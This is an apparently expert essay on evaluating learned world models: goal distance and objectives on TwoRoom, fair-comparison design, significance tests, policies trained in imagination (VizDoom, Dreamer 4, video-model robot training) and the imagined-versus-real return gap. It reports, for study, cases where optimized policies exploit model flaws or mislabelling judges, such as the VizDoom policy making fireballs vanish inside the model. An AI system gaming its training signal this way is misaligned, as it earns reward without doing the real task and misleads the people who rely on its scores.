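Maes and colleagues report that LeWorldModel reaches about 87% of its goals on TwoRoom, but their paper and their code describe different tests. In both, the goal is the agent's position at a later point in a recorded run. That point is 100 steps ahead in the paper's appendix, with 150 steps allowed to reach it, and 25 steps ahead in the code's settings, with 50 allowed. When Singh ran the released checkpoint under both, it reached 84% of the near goals and 14% of the far ones, so only the code's settings gave a result close to the published figure.

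In a starker comparison, Singh kept the same weights, planner and fifty starting points, but replaced the goal 25 steps ahead with the target the recorded agent had been heading for. Successes fell from 42 of 50 episodes (84%) to 4 (8%), even though the step budget rose from 50 to 150, which should have helped. The new goals were much farther away, about 136 units from the start on average instead of 46, in an arena roughly 192 units across.

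The goals 100 steps ahead are also unusual. A recording ends when the agent reaches its target or after 101 frames, so only the 6,056 recordings that lasted that long contain such a goal. The agent had reached its target in just 91 of them, so most far goals are places where it ran out of time. They are still reachable, since a hand-written controller that knew the agent's true position reached all 220 far goals in a related test.

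Preprocessing can matter as much as the choice of goals. The released configuration files omit how to scale the images and actions. The checkpoint's one-step error was 5.1 times that of predicting no movement when the images were scaled wrongly, and 0.41 times when they were scaled correctly. An early run with wrongly scaled actions reached 46% of the near goals instead of 84%, although the program finished normally and passed every automatic check. Singh noticed the mistake because 22 of the 27 failed attempts ended farther from the goal than they started.

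### Near and far goals rank the checkpoints differently

Singh compared the released checkpoint with one trained before these preprocessing mistakes were found and one trained after they were corrected. Relative to predicting no movement, the one-step error was 0.829 for the earlier checkpoint, 0.410 for the released one and 0.116 for the corrected one.

On near goals, success rose with model accuracy, from 78% to 84% to 94%. On far goals with 150 steps, the same three checkpoints succeeded 80%, 14% and 26% of the time, so the least accurate model was by far the best. It still ranked first with 50 steps, at 54%. Lack of time does not fully explain why the other two did poorly, because with 50 steps they finished an average of 122.5 and 116.6 units from the far goals, farther than an agent taking random actions, which finished 111.1 units away.

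The reproduction does not establish what caused the reversal. The earlier checkpoint predicts from one frame and the other two predict from three, so the number of frames could explain the reversal just as well as accuracy could.

### Latent distance stops rising

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, first ruled out the predictor as the bottleneck. When the corrected model predicted 75 steps ahead along recorded runs, three times the planner's 25-step horizon, its error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved.

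Scoring plans by the distance between the predicted code and the goal's code makes sense only if places that are farther apart have codes that are farther apart. Singh encoded images of known positions and compared 7,140 pairs. For the corrected checkpoint, the mean latent distance (the distance between codes) rose from 15.9 for places less than 20 units apart to 20.7 for places 100 to 120 units apart, then fell to 19.9 for places more than 150 units apart. A planner far from its goal therefore gets almost no guidance from this score, and can even improve it by moving away.

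The released checkpoint has the same problem. Its rank correlation between latent and true distance is 0.42, compared with 0.45 for the corrected checkpoint and 0.87 for the earlier one, whose latent distance keeps rising. A fourth checkpoint, with a correlation of 0.85, reached 66% of the far goals. Across these four, success on far goals rises with the correlation. Singh's further claim that success falls as prediction accuracy rises is only partly true, because the corrected checkpoint is more accurate than the released one and also does better on far goals.

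### Replacing only the objective

The codes contain the missing information, since a linear formula can read the agent's position from them almost perfectly. Singh tried two new objectives without retraining the world model:

- **Decoded position** reads the position from each code with a linear formula and scores the distance between positions. Fitting the formula required 350 images with known positions.
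- **Predicted steps** uses a small network to estimate how many steps apart two codes are. The network learns from pairs of frames in the same recording, so it needs no position labels.

| Checkpoint | Near goals, latent distance | Far goals, latent distance | Far goals, decoded position | Far goals, predicted steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 78% | 80% | not tested | not tested |
| Released | 84% | 14% | 70% | 34% |
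| Corrected | 94% | 26% | 88% | 98% |

With predicted steps as the objective, the corrected checkpoint reached far goals as often as near ones, 98% of the time. This objective probably worked best because it accounts for the wall. For pairs of places the same distance apart, the predicted-steps cost is 24% higher when the wall separates them, while the latent-distance cost is 4% lower and the decoded-position cost is unchanged.

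On the released weights, planning succeeded 70% of the time with the simpler objective and 34% with the one that used the step-counting network. Singh blames the network, which was trained on codes of real images but used to score predicted ones. Its average error was 74% higher on predicted codes than on real ones, compared with 3% higher for the corrected checkpoint. The 34% comes from a second version of the network that was also trained on predicted codes, which cut the increase to 11%. But this version's average error on predicted codes was 8.2 steps, lower than the 12.9 steps of the network that succeeded 98% of the time, so average error can't be the whole explanation. The planner may have found action sequences unlike the recorded ones, for which the network's estimates were worse.

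Singh concludes that with a sound objective the most accurate predictor becomes the best long-range planner. The table shows only that the corrected checkpoint with a new objective beats the earlier one with the old objective. Nobody has tested the earlier checkpoint with a new objective. The results also come from one environment and one training seed per checkpoint, and the checkpoints differ in several training settings.

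### A ranking that reverses with the objective

*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, with two models and three seeds. The second model, PLDM, also learns its codes directly from images but has a more complicated training objective. The paper uses 100 distant TwoRoom goals per seed, half of them across the wall, and changes only the score given to predicted outcomes. The replacement score is also learned from the number of steps between recorded frames.

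| Objective | LeWorldModel | PLDM |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 7.0% | 32.7% |
| Predicted steps | 96.7% | 84.0% |
| Predicted steps, trained on shuffled labels | 0% | 0% |

PLDM is clearly better with latent distance. LeWorldModel is ahead with predicted steps, but that lead is less certain because PLDM's results had a standard deviation of 9.5 points across only three seeds. The control with shuffled labels shows that adding a trained network is not enough, and that the network has to learn real step counts. The range of those counts matters too. In a related test, planning succeeded 36.7% of the time with a network trained on frames up to 50 steps apart, compared with 97.5% for one trained on whole episodes. A larger search with latent distance reached only 2.5%.

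The objective is not always the main problem. On the block-pushing task PushT, latent distance already gave 88% success for goals 25 steps ahead, and a learned score did not significantly improve it. Adding a score trained on true block positions raised success from 40.0% to 52.7% for goals 50 steps ahead, and from 16.0% to 22.0% for goals 75 steps ahead. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to other parts of the system, such as predicting contact and recovering from mistakes. A jump like the one from 26% to 98% is therefore more likely in simple navigation than in manipulation.

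It makes sense to report each model's results both with the objective its developers chose and with a shared set of alternatives. If developers claim that plain latent distance works with their model, a test with that distance alone is a fair test of the claim. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, reshape the codes instead of the score, which improved on LeWorldModel with several search methods. But a test with one objective can't show whether the predictions or the distance caused a failure. If an alternative objective needs extra data, such as known positions, every model should get the same data.

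### Other search methods and distances

The search method can change the ranking too. Terver and colleagues studied joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict codes instead of images. They started from DINO-WM and varied one component at a time, including the image encoder, predictor, training procedure and planner. They then combined the best choices in their own model, JEPA-WM.

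The table compares the two models on reaching a target with a Meta-World robot arm (Reach) and on the two-room task Wall. L2 is the straight-line distance between codes, and L1 is the sum of the absolute differences between them. NeverGrad is a library of search methods that explores more widely than CEM here. Adam repeatedly adjusts an action sequence in the direction that lowers the predicted cost.

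| Search and distance | Reach, DINO-WM | Reach, JEPA-WM | Wall, DINO-WM | Wall, JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, L2 | 44.8% | 58.2% | 64.1% | 78.8% |
| CEM, L1 | 45.1% | 55.1% | 48.7% | 46.7% |
| NeverGrad, L2 | 28.1% | 29.3% | 25.3% | 35.4% |
| Adam, L2 | 62.0% | 55.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

On Reach, JEPA-WM beats DINO-WM with CEM but trails it by 6.7 points with Adam. These results are averages over the last ten training epochs and vary by 8 to 10 points, so the deficit could be noise. But at the final checkpoint, DINO-WM leads with Adam by 60.4% to 45.8%, with a standard deviation of less than 4 points across three seeds, so the change in ranking is probably real. On Wall, switching the objective from L2 to L1 turns a 15-point lead into a tie. With Adam, both models almost always fail on Wall because the search gets stuck at the wall or the edge of the image, so the test couldn't distinguish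 even a very good model from a bad one.

Even the choice of checkpoint can change the ranking. On a harder version of Reach with a wall in the way, JEPA-WM leads by 41.6% to 35.1% with CEM when averaged over the last ten epochs, but trails by 29.2% to 31.9% at the final one. The best design choices also vary by task. Larger encoders helped on DROID, a set of real-robot recordings, but not in the simulated tasks. Training on two predicted steps worked best in simulation, while six worked best on DROID.

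Tuning is another possible source of bias. Terver and colleagues report that success is very sensitive to the settings of the CEM planner. They chose these settings through a careful search on DINO-WM, then used them for the other models. Any advantage from this would have gone to DINO-WM, the baseline, so it can't explain JEPA-WM's lead, as tuning on JEPA-WM might have. They also found a bug in the training code of a second baseline, V-JEPA-2-AC, and retrained the model. The public checkpoint scored much lower than the retrained model, so using it would have exaggerated JEPA-WM's advantage.

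### Designing a fair comparison

A fair comparison varies these choices deliberately instead of fixing one combination and hoping that it favours nobody.

1. Check the inputs before planning. Render a recorded state and compare the result with the recorded image, then replay recorded actions and compare the motion. A one-step error worse than predicting no movement usually means that the images or actions are in the wrong format.
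2. Cross the models with the planners and objectives. Two models, two search methods and two objectives make eight combinations. Include each developer's recommended combination.
3. Tune every combination with the same effort, for example twenty settings each, on episodes reserved for tuning. Choosing the best setting on the test episodes would inflate the result.
4. Use identical test episodes, with the same starts, goals and step budgets, and publish the list. State how the goals were chosen and how far away they are.
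5. Test several goal distances and planning horizons, and report them separately. An average can hide a reversal like Singh's.
6. Run controls with random actions, with no world model and with the true simulator.
7. Train each model several times with different random seeds and repeat the test.

Varying the search and the model separately also helps to explain improvements. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) report separate results for goals 100 steps ahead, on which success rose from 10.9% for earlier JEPAs to 46.2%. Their model learns to propose actions as well as predict outcomes, so better candidates and better predictions could both have contributed. Testing the old and new predictors on the same candidates would show how much of the gain came from prediction.

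A random-action control shows how easy the goals are. Random actions reached 18% of Singh's near goals but only 2% of the far ones, so a 20% success rate would be barely better than random on the near goals but much better on the far ones. A control without a world model shows whether the data alone would be enough. Maes and colleagues include a goal-conditioned policy that imitates recorded actions, and Vesessook and Yang found that retrieving the nearest recorded example was a strong control on their deceptive navigation task.

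Planning with the true simulator also requires an objective. If the planner encodes the simulator's images and still uses latent distance, it will still have the flaw that Singh found. A second run that scores true distance along a walkable path removes this flaw. Such a run succeeded in 100% of episodes on the distant TwoRoom goals of Li and colleagues. The planner still succeeded in 99.3% when it used LeWorldModel's own predictions and a network trained to estimate the same path distance from the codes, so neither the predictions nor the search was the main obstacle there.

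The full design is large but manageable in simple environments. Testing every combination of three models, two search methods, three objectives, two goal distances and three seeds, with 150 episodes each, takes 16,200 episodes. Singh's evaluations took 15 to 60 minutes per fifty episodes on a laptop, so the full design would take about 80 to 320 hours at that speed. On a real robot, a tester would have to drop most of the combinations and report which ones.

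### How many episodes settle a difference?

On the near goals, Singh's corrected checkpoint succeeded in 47 of 50 episodes and the released one in 42 of the same 50. This 10-point lead comes from only five episodes, in which the corrected checkpoint succeeded and the released one failed. The two checkpoints had the same outcome in the other 45, so those episodes provide no evidence about which is better.

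If the models were equally good, each of these five episodes would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability that all five favour the same model is

p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

This calculation is the exact McNemar test. The p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the data suggest a difference but don't establish it. Six wins out of six would have given p = 0.031.

To plan a larger test, let δ be the true difference in success rate and ψ the share of episodes in which the two models have different outcomes. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 0.05 level, the number of episodes needed is approximately

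n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))² / δ².

If Singh's figures are exactly right, δ and ψ are both 0.10 and the formula gives 76 episodes, while an exact calculation gives 78. That is optimistic because it assumes the released checkpoint never wins an episode that the corrected one loses. If the two checkpoints' failures were unrelated, only the corrected one would win in about 15% of episodes and only the released one in about 5%. Then ψ is 0.20 and n is about 155. So 80 to 160 episodes would probably be enough to detect a 10-point difference. Detecting a 5-point difference with ψ at 0.20 would take about 630.

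Running more episodes can show which of two trained checkpoints is better, but not which training method is better, because training with another seed might change the result. Singh encountered this problem when testing whether goals behind the wall are harder, using 110 pairs of goals matched for distance and an analysis fixed in advance. The earlier checkpoint reached 79.1% of the goals in the same room and 40.0% of those behind the wall (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸). The corrected checkpoint reached 14.5% and 20.9%, so the effect had disappeared.

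A rough calculation shows how to divide the effort. Suppose success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation τ, and each of k seeds gets n episodes. For two methods with success rates near p, tested on separate episodes, the standard error of the difference is

√(2[τ² + p(1 − p)/n] / k).

For JEPA-WM on Reach with a wall, the standard deviation across three seeds was 11.5 points. With 96 episodes per seed, chance variation between episodes would account for only about 4.6 points. That leaves a τ of roughly 10 points, although three seeds give only a crude estimate. With τ = 10 points and p = 0.8, three seeds with 150 episodes each give a standard error of 8.6 points. Ten seeds with 50 episodes each reduce it to 5.1 points with a similar total number of episodes, but require training more than three times as many models.

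## Training a policy inside the model and testing it outside

One way to test a world model is to train a policy on imagined episodes, freeze it, and run it in the real environment. The tester then compares the trained policy's real return with the starting policy's.

Model errors can do more damage when a policy is trained inside the model than when an agent replans frequently, because no new observations correct the policy during training. The policy may be updated thousands of times on episodes from the same model, and each update can reinforce behaviour that earns reward only because the model is wrong. Testing the policy in the real environment reveals the mistake. Yu and colleagues therefore treat exploitability, distribution shift and uncertainty as especially important for models intended for policy optimization.

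### The VizDoom experiment

The classic demonstration is Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment with Take Cover, a VizDoom scenario. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the agent can only move left, move right or stay put. Its return is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the agent survives more than 750 steps on average over 100 episodes.

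The researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent would die. The policy was a linear formula with 1,088 weights, which were chosen by an evolutionary search. This search was similar to CEM but optimized the policy's weights instead of its actions. Each round tested 64 versions of the policy on 16 imagined episodes each, using 1,024 imagined episodes in total and none from the actual game.

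In early experiments, the search found a policy that exploited flaws in the model. In some imagined episodes, the agent moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form anyway, the agent's movements made it vanish. Neither trick works in the actual game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

Two features of the set-up probably helped the search find these tricks. The model had learned only from random play, so a trained policy could easily reach situations that were rare in the data. The policy also received the second network's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing the internal state of the game engine, so it could learn which movements changed that memory in ways that made the model predict a future without fireballs.

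### Why randomness helped, up to a point

The second network predicts the next code as a mixture of five bell curves rather than a single value. Different curves can represent different events, such as a monster firing or not firing. A setting called the temperature controls how randomly the program samples from this mixture. At a low temperature it nearly always samples from the most likely curve, and at a high temperature it picks unlikely events more often.

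Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and ran them for 100 episodes in the actual game. The ± figures are standard deviations across episodes.

| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
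| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random policy | | 210 ± 108 | |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never shoot, whatever the agent does, because the sampling never switches to the curve in which a fireball forms. The policy gets a nearly perfect imagined score without learning to dodge, and in the actual game it does about as well as random movement. Choosing among the five policies by imagined score would select this one, which survives 899 fewer steps in the actual game than the best policy.

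Raising the temperature brings the fireballs back, so the policy has something to dodge. It also makes tricks like extinguishing a fireball unreliable, because they depend on the model responding in a particular way, which it may not do in all 16 of the noisy episodes used to score the policy. Dodging works under a much wider range of responses.

With too much randomness, the imagined game becomes too hard to learn from. Fireballs move erratically and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason, so the score depends more on luck and less on the policy. At a temperature of 1.30, the real score drops to 753, but it also varies much less between episodes, which Ha and Schmidhuber interpret as a sign of a less risky strategy.

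The gap is closest to zero at a temperature of 1.30, but the highest real score, 1,092, came at 1.15. Finding the best temperature required running the policies in the actual game. Such tests are easy to run in a video game but not on a robot. Because 1,092 is the best of five results, it probably overstates the method's performance slightly.

### Dreamer 4

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) applied the same approach to a far longer task. Its agent, Dreamer 4, has to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft, starting with no items. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to do this. The agent learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never interacted with the game during training.

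Training had three stages. The world model first learned to predict video from past images and actions. The researchers then added outputs that imitate the players' actions and predict rewards for 20 subtasks, such as mining iron ore. The reward labels came from event logs in the recordings, so nobody had to judge success from images. Finally, the researchers trained the policy on imagined continuations of recorded scenes, using the predicted rewards and a penalty for differing too much from the imitation policy.

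The researchers also guarded against optimistic predictions. In half of the training sequences, the player completes a subtask. The researchers used these sequences for imitation but not to train the world model's predictions, because a model trained mostly on successes would predict success too often.

The table gives the percentage of 1,000 hour-long episodes in which each agent obtained a given item. The first agent learned by imitation from scratch. The second also learned by imitation, but started from the world model's trained network. The third is the second agent after further training in imagination.

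| Item | Imitation from scratch | Imitation from the world model | After training in imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 26.5% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

The world model helped in two ways. For the iron pickaxe, starting from its network added 16.3 points before any training in imagination. Learning to predict video apparently taught the network features useful for acting, although the network had also seen more of the recordings than the agent trained from scratch. Training in imagination added another 12.1 points without new recordings. The standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points, so chance variation between episodes can't explain it. The agent trained in imagination got diamonds in seven episodes, and the agent without that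 training got them in none. If the two were equally good, one of them would get all seven successes only 1.6% of the time.

The model is far from a copy of Minecraft. Its memory covers 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes change by themselves. Still, a human player working inside the model could complete 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested.

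### Robot policies trained in video models

In 2026, several groups used video models to improve vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such a policy usually starts by imitating human demonstrations. It then practises in the video model, which predicts the images that follow each short block of actions. When an imagined episode ends, a learned judge labels it a success or a failure.

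*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2026) and *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun et al., 2026) update the policy by reinforcement learning. They run a group of imagined episodes from the same start, then make the actions in the successful ones more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee et al., 2026) uses a simpler method, training the policy to imitate imagined episodes labelled as successes along with successful real ones.

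| Study | Real-robot test | Success before | Success after | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, Franka arm | 3 tasks, 30 trials each | 51.1% | 80.0% | Small image classifier |
| Jiang and colleagues, Piper arm | 3 tasks, 30 trials each | 15.5% | 28.9% | Small image classifier |
| Guo and colleagues | 5 tasks, 50 trials each | 46.0% | 86.8% | Fine-tuned Qwen3-VL |
| Sharma and colleagues | 4 tasks, 50 trials each | 28.5% | 67.5% | GPT-4o |

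These gains were measured on physical robots, but they can't be used to rank the methods because the tasks, robots and starting policies differ. Gains can also differ widely between tasks, which averages don't show. In World-Gymnast, success at putting an eggplant in a sink rose from 4% to 72%, while success at closing a drawer stayed at 62%.

The amount of real data differs too. Guo and colleagues collected 25 demonstrations per task to prepare the starting policy. Then, in each of two rounds, they ran the policy 50 times per task on the robot, retrained the world model on the results and generated 500 imagined episodes per task. Sharma and colleagues used a world model trained on a large public collection of robot recordings and did not train their policy on the four test tasks.

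A policy's own runs are useful for training a world model because they include failures. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded actions in a world model for 50 short clips involving contact with objects, 20 of which had ended in failure. When trained only on expert demonstrations, the model showed success in 11 of those 20 clips. After it was also trained on the policy's own runs, it showed success in only one. A policy practising in the model before this additional training would often have received credit for a failed grasp.

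Imagined success is a poor guide to when training should stop. In WoVR's experiments in the LIBERO simulator, success inside the world model could keep rising while success in the simulator lagged behind. The two agreed better after the researchers retrained the world model on runs of the improved policy. In World-Gymnast, training on more tasks raised imagined success from 74% to 81%, but the researchers measured this inside the type of world model in which the policy had trained, so it is not evidence of better performance on a robot.

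### When the judge is wrong

An imagined success can be false because the video model predicted the wrong outcome or because the judge mislabeled the video. Both errors raise the imagined return, and policy training can exploit either. A tester can separate them by having people label a sample of the imagined episodes. Suppose the judge labels 90% of the episodes as successes, people who watch the same videos label 75% as successes, and the real robot succeeds 60% of the time. The return gap is 30 points, of which 15 come from the judge and 15 from the predicted dynamics.

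Judges make many such errors. Guo and colleagues checked theirs on 40 episodes labelled by hand. When asked for a plain yes or no, it accepted 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures. These error rates matter more on hard tasks, where most episodes fail. The starting policy's real success rate at drawing a circle, for example, was only 22%. At that rate, such a judge would accept about half of all episodes, and roughly 70% of the accepted ones would be failures. Guo and colleagues therefore accepted an episode only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced the number of false successes.

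Rare successes are a problem for reinforcement learning too. World-Gymnast compares eight episodes at a time and gives each the weight

(r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

where r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. With two successes out of eight, each success gets a weight of 1.6. With only one, it gets 2.5. If all eight really failed but the judge accepts one by mistake, that false success gets the larger weight. Without the mistake, training would have discarded the group, because eight equal rewards say nothing about which actions were better.

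How a judge scores a long video also matters. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system of the same kind, slides a window along the video and declares success if any clip scores above a threshold. If a failed episode contained 30 clips and each had an independent 1% chance of being mistaken for a success, the judge would accept the episode 26% of the time. Choosing the threshold on validation data, as *WMPO* does, helps, but a policy may later learn behaviour that the validation data did not include.

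### Where a gain comes from

When a policy improves after training in a world model, the improvement may come from accurate dynamics, a good judge, filtering imagined episodes, extra training, or the real data collected along the way. A comparison can isolate one of these only if the others stay the same. The studies include several useful comparisons, but none covers every source.

| What changes | What stays the same | Success | Study |
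|---|---|---|---|
| Adding imagined successes to real ones | Number of real runs | 75.2% → 86.8%, real robot | Guo and colleagues |
| Adding training in imagination | Recordings and pretrained network | 16.9% → 29.0%, iron pickaxe | Hafner and colleagues |
| Using the improved policy for 1,000 of the world model's training runs | Total of 2,500 runs | 77.5% → 82.5%, LIBERO | Jiang and colleagues |
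| Replacing filtered imitation with reinforcement learning | World model and number of imagined steps | 29% → 67.5%, real robot | Sharma and colleagues |

Most of VLAW's gain in the first row came from imitating successful real runs without a world model, which accounts for 29.2 of the 40.8 points. (The paper's abstract gives the total as 39.2, but its results table gives 40.8.) The imagined episodes added the other 11.6 points, with a standard error of about 3.5. That is a solid gain, but it combines the effects of the dynamics, the judge, the filter and a larger training set. Giving a policy trained without imagined data the same number of updates would show whether extra training explains the gain.

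WoVR's comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the world model, because it varies only which policy produced some of the model's training data. Adding 1,000 more runs of the original policy raised success by 1.7 points, from 75.8% to 77.5%. Using the improved policy for those runs raised it by 6.7 points. The model therefore benefited more from relevant data than from additional data, although the full method also trains the policy in two stages, which may account for part of the difference.

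Jiang and colleagues also changed only the judge, replacing the small classifier with a large vision-language model that scored partial progress. This sped up early learning, but final success was similar and generating episodes took about three times as long. The quality of the judge was therefore not the main obstacle in that experiment, though it might be on tasks where success is harder to see.

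The last row of the table shows that judging a world model by a single training method can mislead. With World-Gymnast's model, imitating filtered successes barely improved on the starting policy's 28.5%, so a tester who tried only this method would have concluded that the model was nearly useless. But the same general method worked well in VLAW, where both the world model and the judge had learned from runs on the target tasks. Sharma and colleagues suggest that imitation is more vulnerable to false successes, which would fit both results, but they did not test this directly.

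Comparisons with other uses of the same resources also need care. Jiang and colleagues started with policies trained on one demonstration per task and gave every method 2,500 real trajectories per group of LIBERO tasks. Reinforcement learning directly on those trajectories raised average success from 40.5% to 44.6%, while WMPO raised it to 50.9% and WoVR to 69.5%. This is good evidence that the world model made better use of the data than direct reinforcement learning. But direct reinforcement learning needs many more trials than it got here, and imitating the successful runs, which worked well for Guo and colleagues, would have been a stronger baseline.

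Sharma and colleagues compared their world model with SIMPLER, a conventional robot simulator. Policies trained in the world model did better on three of the four real tasks, even though SIMPLER included copies of the test scenes. However, the starting policy so rarely completed tasks in SIMPLER that the researchers had to reward partial progress there, but in the world model they rewarded only success. The result favours their system as a whole, but it doesn't establish that the world model's dynamics were more realistic than SIMPLER's.

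*WoVR+* (2026), a follow-up to WoVR published in October, observes that existing methods either ignore the reliability of training in a world model or address only one part of it. To test the dynamics more cleanly, researchers could train the same starting policy in several world models, with the same judge, real data and number of updates, and run every resulting policy on the robot. Where an accurate simulator exists, it could serve as the upper reference, as in planning tests.

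## Measuring the gap between imagined and real return

A policy's real return shows whether training or planning with a model worked, but not whether the model's forecast was accurate. If a developer trains a robot policy in a video model and the model predicts 90% success, the real robot might succeed 90% of the time or 20%. The return gap, imagined return minus real return, measures the forecast's error for the plans and policies that optimization selects. Its size depends on several choices that the tester has to make and report.

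### The protocol

1. Freeze the model, including its reward model and any value function. If anyone retrains it on the test runs, the test no longer applies to the model in use.
2. Choose start states that were not in the training data, and fix the horizon, the discount and the rule that ends an episode.
3. Optimize a plan or policy in the model with a stated optimizer and budget.
4. Record its imagined return from each start state. If the model's predictions are random, run it again with fresh random numbers, because the search may have picked it partly for lucky draws.
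5. Execute it from the same start states and compute the real return with the same horizon and discount.
6. Subtract the real from the imagined return for each start state, and report the average with an interval.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for reference policies that nobody optimized in this model.

If dᵢ is the difference for start state i, the gap is the average d̄, and its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n differences. With 50 start states, a gap of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 4, the standard error is 0.57 and the 95% interval is about 1.4 to 3.6. Pairing the returns by start state helps because some states are easier than others, which affects both returns.

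On a real robot, it is easier to run the real episodes first. *WoVR+* describes 120 real runs for each of two policies on three tasks, and 120 imagined runs that each started from the first images of the matching real run. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.97 across the six combinations. The same pairs could also be used to calculate the gap, which correlation does not measure. Suppose 18 of 120 pairs succeed only in the model and 6 only on the robot. The gap is then (18 − 6)/120, or 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.0 points.

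Errors can cancel in an average. If the model overestimates return by 3 from half the starting states and underestimates it by 3 from the rest, the gap is zero. Yu and colleagues therefore define a second measure, full-horizon value error, which averages the absolute difference between imagined and real return over a set of policies. This measure would be 3 if the same errors occurred across policies instead of starting states. It makes sense to report both measures, because the signed gap shows the direction of the error and the absolute version shows its typical size.

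Yu and colleagues also suggest searching for plans with the highest predicted value and executing a safe subset of them. This is sensible on hardware, but the tester then measures the gap only for plans that passed the safety filter. The filter may have removed the plans with the largest gaps, so the tester should report how many plans the filter rejected.

Robotics researchers developed a related measure for conventional simulators. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, describes the Simulation Optimization Bias, which estimates how well a policy optimized on one set of simulator variants transfers to others from the same distribution. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) derives it from the optimality gap used in optimization theory. The method gives an upper confidence bound as well as an estimate. Such a bound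 is also useful for the return gap, since someone deciding whether a policy is safe to run cares more about how large the gap could be than about its average.

### Horizon and discount

Suppose a model predicts every reward 0.1 too high. Without discounting, the gap is 1 over 10 steps and 10 over 100 steps. With discounting, the gap over 100 steps is 6.3 for γ = 0.99 and 1.0 for γ = 0.9. The model's error is the same in all four cases, so gaps from papers with different horizons or discounts can't be compared directly.

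Dividing by the horizon would correct for this only if the error per step were constant, but errors in the predicted state usually build up. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a bound on the difference between the imagined and true return of one action sequence. Without discounting, and when the model neither amplifies nor damps earlier errors, the part of the bound due to transition errors grows with the square of the horizon, while the part due to the reward model's own error grows in proportion to the horizon. It is best to measure the gap at several horizons, including the one the planner uses.

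A gap of 50 is small if returns range up to 1,000 but large if they range up to 60. Dividing the gap by the real return adjusts for this scale, but the resulting percentage becomes meaningless when the real return is near zero. Dividing by the difference in real return between a weak and a strong reference policy is usually safer.

### Terminal values

Many short-horizon planners add a learned estimate of later rewards, called the terminal value, to the rewards they predict. Errors in this estimate can create a gap even if the model predicts every state and reward correctly. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step forever, which is worth 100 with γ = 0.99, but the value function estimates 110. A planner that looks three steps ahead then overestimates the return by 0.99³ × 10 ≈ 9.7.

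It helps to report two gaps. The first compares predicted and real rewards over the planned steps only, which tests the dynamics and the reward model. The second compares the full score, including the terminal value, with the real return until the end of the episode. Comparing the full score with the real rewards of the planned steps alone would be wrong, because the two cover different periods.

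A value function also estimates the return of a particular policy, which may not be the one that acts. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) studied MR.Q and TD-MPC2, two algorithms in which the value function learns to evaluate a policy network. TD-MPC2 normally chooses actions with a short-horizon planner, while MR.Q normally doesn't. The researchers compared the estimated values with the true discounted return of whichever policy was acting. When they added the planner to MR.Q, the value function overestimated the return in nearly every environment. Their explanation is that the planner collects data with its own actions, while training requires value estimates for the policy network's actions, which the data no longer cover well.

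*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) questions whether value error is the right measure. Value functions are trained partly on their own estimates, so they are unlikely to match observed returns exactly. The paper suggests comparing the average predicted reward with the average reward collected in evaluation, which avoids the value function. But errors in terminal values still affect the choices of a planner that relies on them, so this comparison can only supplement the full one.

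### Learned rewards

If the model predicts both states and rewards, the tester can separate the two sources of error by applying the learned reward model to the real episode. Suppose the imagined return is 10.5, the learned reward model gives the real episode a return of 9.0, and the true return is 8.0. Of the total gap of 2.5, 1.5 arises because the imagined episode differed from the real one, and 1.0 because the reward model overestimated the real episode's rewards.

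The first part can also include reward errors. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* notes that a reward model that is accurate on true states can become inaccurate late in a rollout, because its inputs are predicted states that have drifted. Computing both returns with the true reward function removes the reward model from the comparison, but then the test no longer measures the imagined return that the optimizer used.

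### Episodes cut short

A simulated walker earns a reward of 1 per step and falls after 40 of 100 steps, which ends the episode. If the model doesn't predict the fall, the imagined return is 100, the real return is 40 and the gap is 60. A tester who compares only the first 40 steps would find no gap. After a failure, the missing rewards should count as zero. If an episode stops only because time ran out, the missing rewards are unknown, so the tester should cut the imagined rollout to the same length or exclude starting points too close to the time limit.

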